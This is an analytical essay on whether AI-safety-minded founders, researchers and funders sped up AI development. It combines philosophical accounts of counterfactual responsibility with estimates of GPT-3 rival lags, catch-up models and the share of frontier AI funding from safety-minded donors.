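In cases of preemption, the score depends on how we describe the events. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1 and Billy scores 0, because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. This means imagining that Billy throws and misses, although he never misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, Suzy's score returns to 1/2. A lab that moved first while one equally capable rival waited would therefore score either 1/2 or 1, and the rival would score 0.

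These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. When S and G are simultaneous substitutes, each scores 1/2 and the chipmakers score 1, for a sum of 2. In the same example, S's Shapley value was 10 months out of 60, or one sixth.

The formula also needs a result that either happened or didn't, whereas acceleration is a matter of degree. In the original example, the capability arrived 66 months early with everyone present, 60 months early without S, and 48 months early without G. S's score depends on which milestone we ask about:

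| Result | S's degree of responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 48 months early | 1/2 | S becomes decisive once G is absent |
| At least 60 months early | 0 | C and G are enough, and C and S never get that far |
| At least 66 months early | 1 | The result already depends on S |

All three results are true of the same history, so a critic could cite the last row and a defender the middle row without either making an arithmetic error.

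As with Shapley values, the scores depend on how we define the actors. Chockler and Halpern show that treating ten of the eleven voters as a single actor raises the remaining voter's score from 1/6 to 1/2. They also suggest weighting actors by size. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a rotten porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would have brought it down. The basic formula gives each person a score of 1/2, while the weighted version gives them 9/10 and 1/10.

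"Responsibility and Blame" defines an actor's degree of blame as the average of the degrees of responsibility that the actor thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a founder might think it equally likely that there is one equally fast rival already at work and that there is none. The founder's responsibility would be 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the degree of blame is (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 3/4. We could also use the beliefs that the founder should have had, as a court might with a doctor who failed to read about a drug's side effects.

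On this account, the defence reduces blame without removing it. American courts do not always reduce liability in the same way. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, its owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Chockler and Halpern also say they are not measuring moral responsibility, since their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was in part responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on his alternatives. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) extends this work by defining a group's blameworthiness and apportioning it among the members.

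### Glover on side effects

Glover accepts the third step in its pure form. He thinks an act is not wrong if the total consequences would be the same without it. He denies that this is often the case, because people who use the defence usually look at one consequence and ignore the rest.

The weapons scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while the applicant who would otherwise get the job may not care whether research is useful, so it matters which of them takes it. Taking the job makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues, and refusing it on principle makes it a little less respectable. An applicant who was turned down wouldn't have that second effect, because they would only complain about the shortage of jobs. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to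 keep deceiving people, and may become less honest in the rest of their life.

Small effects on other people can also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. A party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. Similarly, a respected researcher who joins an AI company might persuade a colleague to follow, and that colleague might persuade another, even though the company could have filled the researcher's job with someone else.

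Glover has a separate answer for people who say their contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's fraction of the harm rather than treat it as zero. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose work brings a model forward by an hour cannot treat that hour as zero. But this doesn't answer the defence that a substitute would have done the same work. If another bandit would take any bean the first one left, the villagers would have no more to eat when the first one held back.

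Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may influence nobody by refusing. Glover's view then permits the weapons work, and many readers will think that conclusion is wrong.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that what a person does matters morally, as well as what happens. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain tells a visitor that if he shoots one himself, the other nineteen will go free. Williams did not say that the visitor should refuse, but for this reason he denied that the answer was obvious. Glover uses the name "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist, for the stronger view that one must never be the person through whom evil comes. He replies that the principle lets people keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it, and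 that we can admire the character of someone who refuses without thinking the refusal right.

Glover's reply works well when refusing means nineteen more people die. It is weaker when a substitute would do exactly the same thing, because then refusing harms nobody. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company on the Solzhenitsyn principle does no harm if the next applicant is just as careful. If the next applicant is less careful, refusing could do harm, and the engineer is in a position similar to the visitor's.

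### Parfit and his change of mind

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues directly against the third step. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither person made the outcome worse, given what the other did. If we judge acts only by their individual effects, we must conclude that neither did wrong, which Parfit called absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

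Parfit then had to say who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This seems to give the right answer when two labs build the same thing at once, since both belong to the group and neither can use the other as an excuse. But if we include the chipmakers, who could have prevented the result on their own, they become the smallest group and the rule strangely excludes both labs. The rule also works poorly for preemption, because a rival that only stood ready did not act, so there is no other act to group with the first lab's.

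Parfit himself made the strongest reply. In the 1988 draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. Each shooter, taken alone, did nothing objectively wrong, because the man would have died anyway. But blame depends on what people intended and had reason to believe, and this is enough to condemn most shooters:

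- If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder, and it would be no injustice to punish each as a murderer.
- If they agreed to shoot together, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the agreement made the other's shot more likely.
- If there was even a slight chance that the other would hold back, and holding back cost nothing, each should have held back.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot and there was no agreement, blame depends on why they shot.

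AI founders who use the defence usually place themselves in the last case. They can honestly do so only if they were nearly certain that their rivals would act anyway, and did not make those rivals more likely to act. Small doubts matter when the stakes are high. In the earlier example of perfect substitutes, even a 5% chance that the large firms would stay out meant an expected acceleration of 3 months.

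Founders can answer the third case by arguing that if a careful lab stays out alone, less careful labs may take its place. Parfit allowed for cases where one person holding back alone makes things worse. The problem then becomes one of coordination, and each person has to predict what the others will do.

Parfit also gave an example in which preemption might be a kindness. Someone poisons a traveller's water bottle before a trip across a desert, a second person punctures the bottle, and the traveller dies of thirst. If the second person knew about the poison and hoped the traveller would reach an oasis in time, Parfit would say they were trying to save a life. The same act with a bad motive may deserve blame. Founders who believed that a more dangerous lab was about to build AGI can compare themselves to the well-meaning puncturer. The comparison depends on whether the other lab really posed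 that danger, and on whether the founders had good reason to think it did.

### Kutz on taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejected the third step by arguing that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make or could expect to make. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have happened even if any one crew had been absent, but Kutz held each airman accountable for it because each intended to do his part in the raid.

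This idea fits the staff of an AI company well. An engineer who joins to help build AGI shares that aim with colleagues, so the engineer's responsibility doesn't depend on whether someone else would have taken the job. The idea fits rival labs less well. DeepMind and OpenAI each wanted to build AGI, but they had no shared plan to do it.

The most serious objection is that participation seems too weak a basis for accountability when it has no causal connection to the harm. Suppose an engineer joins a lab wholeheartedly, but the lab discards all of their work. It seems odd to hold the engineer accountable for the lab's products in the same way as the colleagues who made them. Critics of Kutz can also give a causal explanation of his central case. Many of the Dresden crews contributed to the fire and would pass the NESS test, although none was indispensable. If that is why they are accountable,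 then causal involvement matters, and the "it would have happened anyway" defence fails because it confuses involvement with making a difference.

### Choosing a policy

In an online exchange in 2025, Jaan Tallinn responded to people who ask why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He denied that AI development would have been much slower without his money, which he considers replaceable. But he granted that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who uses the same reasoning. If a hundred people reason alike about an investment, each should ask what would happen if all hundred invested.

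Tallinn described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He noted that the policies of Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Coefficient Giving, and of the Future of Life Institute were correlated with his. He also mentioned Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, who had recently said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

Dai replied that he does not endorse using functional decision theory here, because he is very confused about how to apply it. His best guess was that human decisions are hardly correlated in the way the theory requires, because people differ in their ethical views and their attitudes to risk and money. The group whose choices are correlated with one's own might therefore be little more than copies of oneself in other possible universes.

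Even if Dai is wrong about this, Tallinn may have conceded too much. Treating a choice as a shared policy weakens the defence only if enough of the people who would have stepped in share that policy. If Tallinn, Moskovitz and everyone who reasons like them had refused to invest, and venture capitalists who weren't worried about extinction had supplied the money, the shared refusal would have changed no more than one investor's refusal. The criticism is stronger when the likely substitutes were also worried about AI, as the other candidates for a job on a company's safety team might be.

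Dai had different reasons for declining. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become personally involved in something he thought would increase the risk. He also worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. The first reason is one of Glover's side effects, the second is close to the Solzhenitsyn principle, and none of the three depends on whether Anthropic needed his money. In reply to similar points, Tallinn said that the signal of approval had made him hesitate too. He thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that having investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better to him.

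## Would deep learning have advanced as fast without safety-minded actors?

Most recent AI progress has come from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The claim that this progress would have happened without safety-minded actors can mean that it would have happened eventually, by the same date, or in much the same form.

Each version needs different evidence. If several groups found the same methods independently, the methods would probably have been found eventually. To show that they would have been found just as soon, we need evidence about timing, such as how long rivals took to build a comparable model. The form AI would have taken depends on what those rivals wanted it for and whether they would have let the public use it.

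### Independent routes to the same methods

The breakthroughs that started the deep learning boom owe little to the safety community. Graphics chips became fast and cheap because people bought them to play video games. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two of these chips to train AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign contest with a similar network the year before, so the approach was already known without AlexNet. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation.

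The finding that bigger models improve predictably is a harder case, because it is often credited to people at OpenAI who worried about AI risk. But a team at the Chinese search company Baidu published much of the idea in December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's well-known paper. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, and measured how often the models made mistakes on new examples. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics chip.

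In all four fields, errors followed a power law:

error = a × (amount of training data)^b

Here a and b are constants, and b is negative. For translation, b was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut errors by about 8%, and ten times the data cut them by about 25%. Better network designs lowered a but did not change b, so a company could estimate in advance how far extra data would cut errors. The paper recommends the method for setting accuracy targets and deciding how much data to collect, and gives no safety motive.

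The precedent has limits. The Baidu team mainly varied the amount of data, and some of its translation models had only 17 or 48 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI's 2020 paper covered much larger transformers and showed how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The two efforts also weren't fully separate. Hestness and colleagues cite earlier results from a 2016 Baidu speech-recognition paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later became a leader of the scaling work at OpenAI.

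Duplicate discoveries are common in science. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and argued that inventions become likely once the necessary knowledge exists. Robert Merton examined 264 such cases in work published in 1961. This is good evidence that somebody else would eventually have found the scaling laws, but poor evidence about when. Only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more, a gap that would amount to an enormous acceleration in AI.

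In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives an example of a valuable idea that went unused for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists technologies people have deliberately held back, such as human cloning, nuclear energy and a vaccine against strep A, whose human trials American regulators banned for decades. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think. Language models before 2020 were more like penicillin than these other technologies, since no regulator or taboo stood in their way and they needed only someone who thought the idea was worth a large amount of money.

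### Who was willing to pay?

Few well-funded laboratories openly aimed at general AI between 2015 and 2020. The main ones, DeepMind and OpenAI, both had founders who talked about its dangers. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* says it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars training language models, or wanted to.

Google was willing to spend millions on language systems before GPT-3, at least when it had a use in mind. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) compares the computing power used to train various systems, and two of the most expensive for their time came from Google. Its translation system of September 2016 used about 350 times as much as the trend for language systems predicted. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google described a chatbot called Meena that had taken more than a third of GPT-3's computing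 power. At GPT-3's estimated price, that would have cost about $4 million.

Google and most other companies were not convinced that a much larger general-purpose text model would be worth the price. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes Cottier's study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build one, but had not grasped how useful it would be or how predictably such models would improve with size. Baidu is an even clearer case, because its researchers had published evidence of that predictability, yet the company didn't announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until four years later, in December 2021.

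The same companies were also slow to let the public use what they had built. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, 38 months after it described Meena and only after ChatGPT had become widely popular. Without OpenAI, language models might have spent several more years inside translation and search products, where few outsiders would have noticed how capable they were. This is the best evidence that safety-minded founders changed the form AI took, although selling access to a model was also an ordinary business decision.

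Concern about safety also seems to have delayed some publications. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published its rival model, Gopher, nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee described the GPT-3 delay as something the company could do for the sake of AGI safety, but added that a matter of months "doesn't really count".

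### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The table shows how many calendar months passed before other organisations announced language models of similar or greater size. The dates for the first three are from *LLMs Tracker* (2023), a list compiled by the American think tank SCSP.

| Model | Organisation | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Alpha | Huawei and Chinese partners | April 2021 | 11 |
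| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 23 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 24 |

SCSP also lists Google's Switch Transformer, from January 2021, which has more parameters than GPT-3. The table leaves it out because the model uses only a small part of its network for each word, so its parameter count isn't comparable. PanGu-Alpha is in the table but is a weak match for GPT-3, because it was trained on far less text and was probably less capable.

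Labs can announce a model long after they finish training it. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, so the gap would be 14 months. Counting from the GPT-3 paper compares one model's announcement with the other's completion, and shortens the gap to seven months, which would make OpenAI seem to have made less difference.

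Gopher is also a weak substitute because safety researchers were involved in building it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the team began building larger language models soon after he arrived because it wanted them for alignment research. GPT-3 then gave the project "an organizational push". DeepMind might have built such a model without these researchers, but a counterfactual that removes the safety community from OpenAI must also remove it from DeepMind. The first close match from a company not motivated by alignment research may be HyperCLOVA, which came 12 months after GPT-3, or Jurassic-1, which came 15 months after.

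Even these lags measure how quickly companies followed GPT-3, not how quickly they would have built similar models without it. According to Rethink Priorities, publicity about GPT-3 sped up the development of similar models more than anything else, including donated computing power and free software. Much of that publicity came weeks after the paper, when people with access to the model began posting examples of its output online.

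Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months each, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. If we add six months to the actual lags, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Google would have announced PaLM 29 months after it. If Naver gained as much from GPT-3's example as Google did, HyperCLOVA would have come 18 months after the paper.

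He also estimated how surprising GPT-3 was by asking when the field would otherwise have expected such a model, and averaged three answers:

| Basis | Expected after GPT-3's actual date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 months | 50% |
| A remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab | 12 months | 20% |

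The weighted average is (25 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.5) + (12 × 0.2), or about 11 months. This average depends heavily on the weights, because the first two rows differ by almost two years even though they use the same data. Cottier prefers the second because GPT-3's rivals would also have been unusually large models. He acknowledges that the last row relies on an offhand comment.

Rethink Priorities also gives a lower estimate for a slightly different question. It estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, someone else would have discovered one or the other after about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. This is an easier target than a finished model because a paper on scaling laws would be enough. The intervals are wide enough to include both this estimate and the 13 months for DeepMind, but the two central estimates are hard to reconcile unless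 the laws came well before the model. The project relied on nine models from a single field and on a good deal of intuition, as its summary says.

All these figures assume a world without GPT-3 in which everything before it happened as it did. If the safety community had never existed, DeepMind and OpenAI might not have existed either, and GPT-2 might not have prompted other companies to build larger models. Deep learning could then be much more than 6 to 18 months behind. But the gap could be smaller than this suggests, because the same researchers might have done similar work at Google or a university.

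### Why today's crowd doesn't settle the matter

Many developers now compete to build large language models. In 2026, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* reported that a Chinese lab had released an open model that almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost far less to use. There was much less competition in the years after GPT-3. As late as November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download.

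If one of today's leading labs closed, several others would soon do most of what it had planned. This doesn't show that OpenAI was as replaceable in 2016, because nobody knew then that large language models would work, that customers would pay for them, or roughly how to build them. Today's labs learned much of this from OpenAI and the companies that followed it. By the 2026 essay's own account, American efforts spurred on the Chinese lab. If so, that lab is a result of the earlier work and not evidence that the work was unnecessary.

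In the earlier forest-fire example, some people brought oil because they saw the flames, and we can't assume they would have started the fire themselves. A fair test would count the organisations that had the money and skill in 2016 and were also likely to make the same bet. Google had the money and skill, but it is unclear how long it would have taken to make the bet.

Any delay in developing large language models is unlikely to have lasted decades, because so many capable companies would probably not all have overlooked them for that long. As the cost fell, smaller organisations could also have tried. Rethink Priorities estimates that by 2022 a group with $10 million to spend on computing could have built a model like GPT-3 with about four experienced people.

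### Would a late start have caught up?

Suppose OpenAI had never built GPT-3 and a rival had built something similar a year later. Later AI systems might have been delayed by less than a year, because the rival would have started with better chips. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested more generally that after a temporary slowdown, progress may "gradually partially catch up" to its earlier trend.

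The cost of copying GPT-3 gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run, and that Meta spent about $1.7 million on computing to train the equally large OPT-175B two years later. A company entering the field in 2022 with $12 million could therefore have trained its first model with roughly seven times as much computation as GPT-3.

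A simple model shows how much of a delay would remain. Let s be the number of times per year that spending on the largest training run doubles, and c the number of times per year that the computation available per dollar doubles. A world that starts late misses some growth in spending but none of the improvement in chips, so

remaining delay = late start × s / (s + c)

If spending doubles every year and computation per dollar doubles every two years, s is 1 and c is 0.5. A world that starts 12 months late spends half as much on its largest run at any given date, and so has half as much computation. Computation doubles every eight months, so that world is only eight months behind, having caught up by four months.

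This result depends on the assumption that chips would have improved just as fast without demand from AI. The next table changes that assumption and also includes a limit on spending.

| Assumption | Delay left from a 12-month late start |
|---|---|
| Chips improve regardless of AI demand | 8 months |
| Half of chip progress waits for AI demand | 10 months |
| All chip progress waits for AI demand | 12 months |
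| Chips improve regardless, and spending reaches the same ceiling in both worlds | 0 months, once both reach the ceiling |

For the period around GPT-3, the assumption about chips is fairly sound. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Nvidia announced the A100 in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 can't have been the reason for designing it. Nvidia did have AI in mind, but its customers already wanted chips for image recognition, translation and many other uses. The assumption is much weaker for the years after ChatGPT, when language models became a main reason to design new chips and build factories for them. Without that boom, developers trying to catch up would have had less computing power.

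Chips also account for only part of the fall in cost. Meta built on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training very large models, and so did the makers of Jurassic-1 and several other systems. Nvidia first published it in September 2019 with a model that Cottier describes as heavily based on GPT-2. Without OpenAI, a late starter would have had the better chips but perhaps not this software. Developers copying GPT-3 could also read about its design. Rethink Priorities estimates that published settings saved the volunteer group EleutherAI about a month on its attempt, and that the lack of free training software delayed the group by about two months.

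The other assumption is that somebody is ready to spend as soon as the chips are good enough. In the example, if everyone hesitates for one more year, the start is 24 months late and the remaining delay doubles to 16 months. Google's indifference before GPT-3 and the eleven-year delay with penicillin are reasons to take this possibility seriously. But falling prices make hesitation less likely to last, because a bet that only a few companies could afford at $12 million was affordable for many more at $1.7 million.

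The AI company Conjecture has a more basic objection to Christiano's argument that advancing AI now uses up easy gains. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that there is no clear line between using up such gains and discovering new capabilities. It also argues that because progress is exponential, a slight increase in progress now can bring a catastrophe significantly closer.

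That last step doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If AI progress doubles every eight months, a one-off increase of 1% brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, about three and a half days. For the lead to grow over time, the increase would also have to raise the growth rate, for example by attracting more researchers and investors. This may well have happened after GPT-3, but showing that it did requires separate evidence.

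Conjecture makes a stronger argument when it warns that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher reasons the same way. In the same example, a hundred separate increases of 1% would bring later milestones forward by about eleven and a half months, even though each researcher's work would make a difference of only a few days.

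## How much of the money behind frontier AI came from safety-minded funders?

Few organisations were ready to fund large language models before 2020, so the early labs' funders may have mattered a great deal. Some of these funders were worried about AI, and they supplied much of the money in a few early rounds but almost none of the total.

The exact share depends on who counts as safety-minded. A strict count includes Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a foundation concerned with risks from new technology. It also includes, more doubtfully, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave to AI safety work but had broader main aims. A loose count adds Thiel and Musk, who had supported or voiced concern about AI but also had other reasons to invest.

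| Years | Recipient | Sum and payer | Stated reason | Strict share of recipient's money to date | Loose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | DeepMind | About $2 million from Thiel, $5 million from Musk, an unknown sum from Tallinn, and others | Musk: to monitor DeepMind's work | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2014 | DeepMind | $400–650 million (reported) from Google, to buy the company | To strengthen Google's AI research | None of the later money | None of the later money |
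| 2016–2020 | OpenAI | $133 million in gifts, including about $38 million from Musk and $30 million from Open Philanthropy | Musk: a counterweight to Google. Open Philanthropy: a role in safety and governance | 23% | 51% |
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion from Microsoft | A financial return | 3% | 6% |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz, CERR and others | Tallinn: to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety | Probably most | Probably most |
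| 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX | Anthropic: to study the safety of large models | At least 71% | At least 71% |
| 2019–2023 | OpenAI | $13 billion in total from Microsoft | A financial return | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2023–early 2025 | Anthropic | About $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, including money promised | A return, and a large cloud customer | At most 6% | At most 6% |

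### DeepMind's introductions

The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major backer. Hassabis met Musk through Thiel's venture firm, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk invested $5 million to monitor what DeepMind was doing. Tallinn, who had become worried about AI in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays, invested too.

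Yudkowsky therefore influenced all three investments, although he had no money of his own to invest. But DeepMind also raised money from Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's firm, Horizons Ventures, which had no such connection to Yudkowsky.

Google's purchase price went to DeepMind's shareholders and did not pay for research. Google then funded the research on a much larger scale than the first investors had. In 2018 alone, DeepMind lost £470 million (roughly $600 million), and its parent company covered the loss.

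### The gifts to OpenAI

The sale of DeepMind left Musk and others worried that Google would control the most powerful AI. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (The Ringer, 2026). In another email that June, he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested Moskovitz as one of five people to govern the proposed lab (The Verge, 2026). Musk later said OpenAI's purpose was to be "a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023). He was motivated partly by safety and partly by wanting to stop Google from winning, so he belongs only in the loose count.

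OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. They had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide, according to OpenAI (2024). OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that the nonprofit received about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020.

Musk said in 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $100 million. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) checked tax filings, found $75.8 million from other donors, and concluded that Musk could have given at most $57.4 million. His later lawsuit against OpenAI revealed another gift, $20 million in 2018 from Gabe Newell, the head of the video-game company Valve, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. If the $75.8 million did not already include Newell's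 money under another name, Musk could have given at most $37.4 million. That is close to the $38 million he stated in testimony, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The clearest example of safety-minded funding is Open Philanthropy's (2017) grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

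OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. The whole grant therefore came from a safety-minded funder, but not all of it paid for safety work. People at the two organizations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

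The grant made up 23% of all the gifts OpenAI's nonprofit received up to 2020. Comparing it with the announced $1 billion would understate its share at 3%.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and the other named investors were Moskovitz, CERR, James McClave and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The company did not publish individual amounts, so "probably most" in the table is a judgement based on the investors' names.

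Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Tallinn and CERR invested again, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also took part. FTX paid about $500 million of the total for shares without voting rights.

Whether safety-minded funders paid for Anthropic's early work depends largely on how we classify FTX. FTX supplied 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds, so the safety-minded share is at least 71% if FTX counts and at most 29% if it doesn't. It arguably counts because Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist whose foundation made grants for AI safety. But he also ran a trading business that made many investments for profit, and a court later convicted him of defrauding his customers. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, largely to investors with no link to AI safety.

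### Shares by period

Microsoft's backing for OpenAI reached $13 billion by 2023, a total Musk's lawyer cited in court, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. About $10 billion of that was the deal announced in January 2023. The best measure for the most recent period is capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, from figures compiled by the Financial Times, that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

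| Period | Money counted | Total | Safety-minded, loose count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to mid-2019 | Gifts to OpenAI (including a few up to 2020) | $0.13 billion | $0.07 billion | 51% |
| Mid-2019 to 2022 | Microsoft in OpenAI, and Anthropic's first two rounds | $3.7 billion | $0.5–0.7 billion | 14–19% |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic | $21 billion | Negligible | About 0% |
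| 2025 and 2026 | Capital spending by four technology firms | $1,135 billion | Negligible | About 0% |

Safety-minded funders supplied at most 3% of the money over the first three periods. Their share falls to about 0.07% once the four firms' capital spending is included. Those firms also use their data centres for shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and the last total overlaps a little with the one before it. If only half of the capital spending was for AI, the share would still be only about 0.13%.

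The first row overstates the community's importance because it covers only one nonprofit. TechCrunch found that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, put another $50 million into OpenAI's new for-profit arm in 2018 through his foundation. Including that money lowers the share from 51% to 37%. Adding DeepMind's 2018 loss to the gifts instead lowers the share to about 9%, without counting spending by Google's other AI researchers. Safety-minded funders therefore provided a large part of two companies' early money, but probably never much of the whole field's.

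### Would someone else have paid?

An investor's share of a company's funding can understate or overstate the investor's effect. If the company would have closed without its first $2 million, that money made everything it did later possible, including work that cost billions. But if another investor was waiting with the same terms, the first one only took that investor's place.

Suppose a company makes a capability arrive A months sooner. Without a particular investor, there is a probability p that nobody else would have funded the company. Otherwise it would have found the money d months later, and all its work would have slipped by the same amount. Then

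expected acceleration from the investor = p × A + (1 − p) × d

If A is 12 months and d is one month, the investor is responsible for 6.5 months of acceleration when p is 50%, but only about 1.6 months when p is 5%. The result depends heavily on how many other people were willing to invest, and the formula doesn't include the amount invested.

DeepMind in 2010 probably had the highest p. Few investors took AGI seriously, and the company had nothing to sell. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the range of respectable opinion. Horizons Ventures' investment shows that DeepMind could find other money, but it is weaker evidence about who would have invested first.

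Moskovitz pointed out in a 2023 forum discussion that OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so the grant could not have decided whether the lab existed. He thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors sooner, or that its first donors might have given more. He was sceptical that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating", a remark quoted by TechCrunch.

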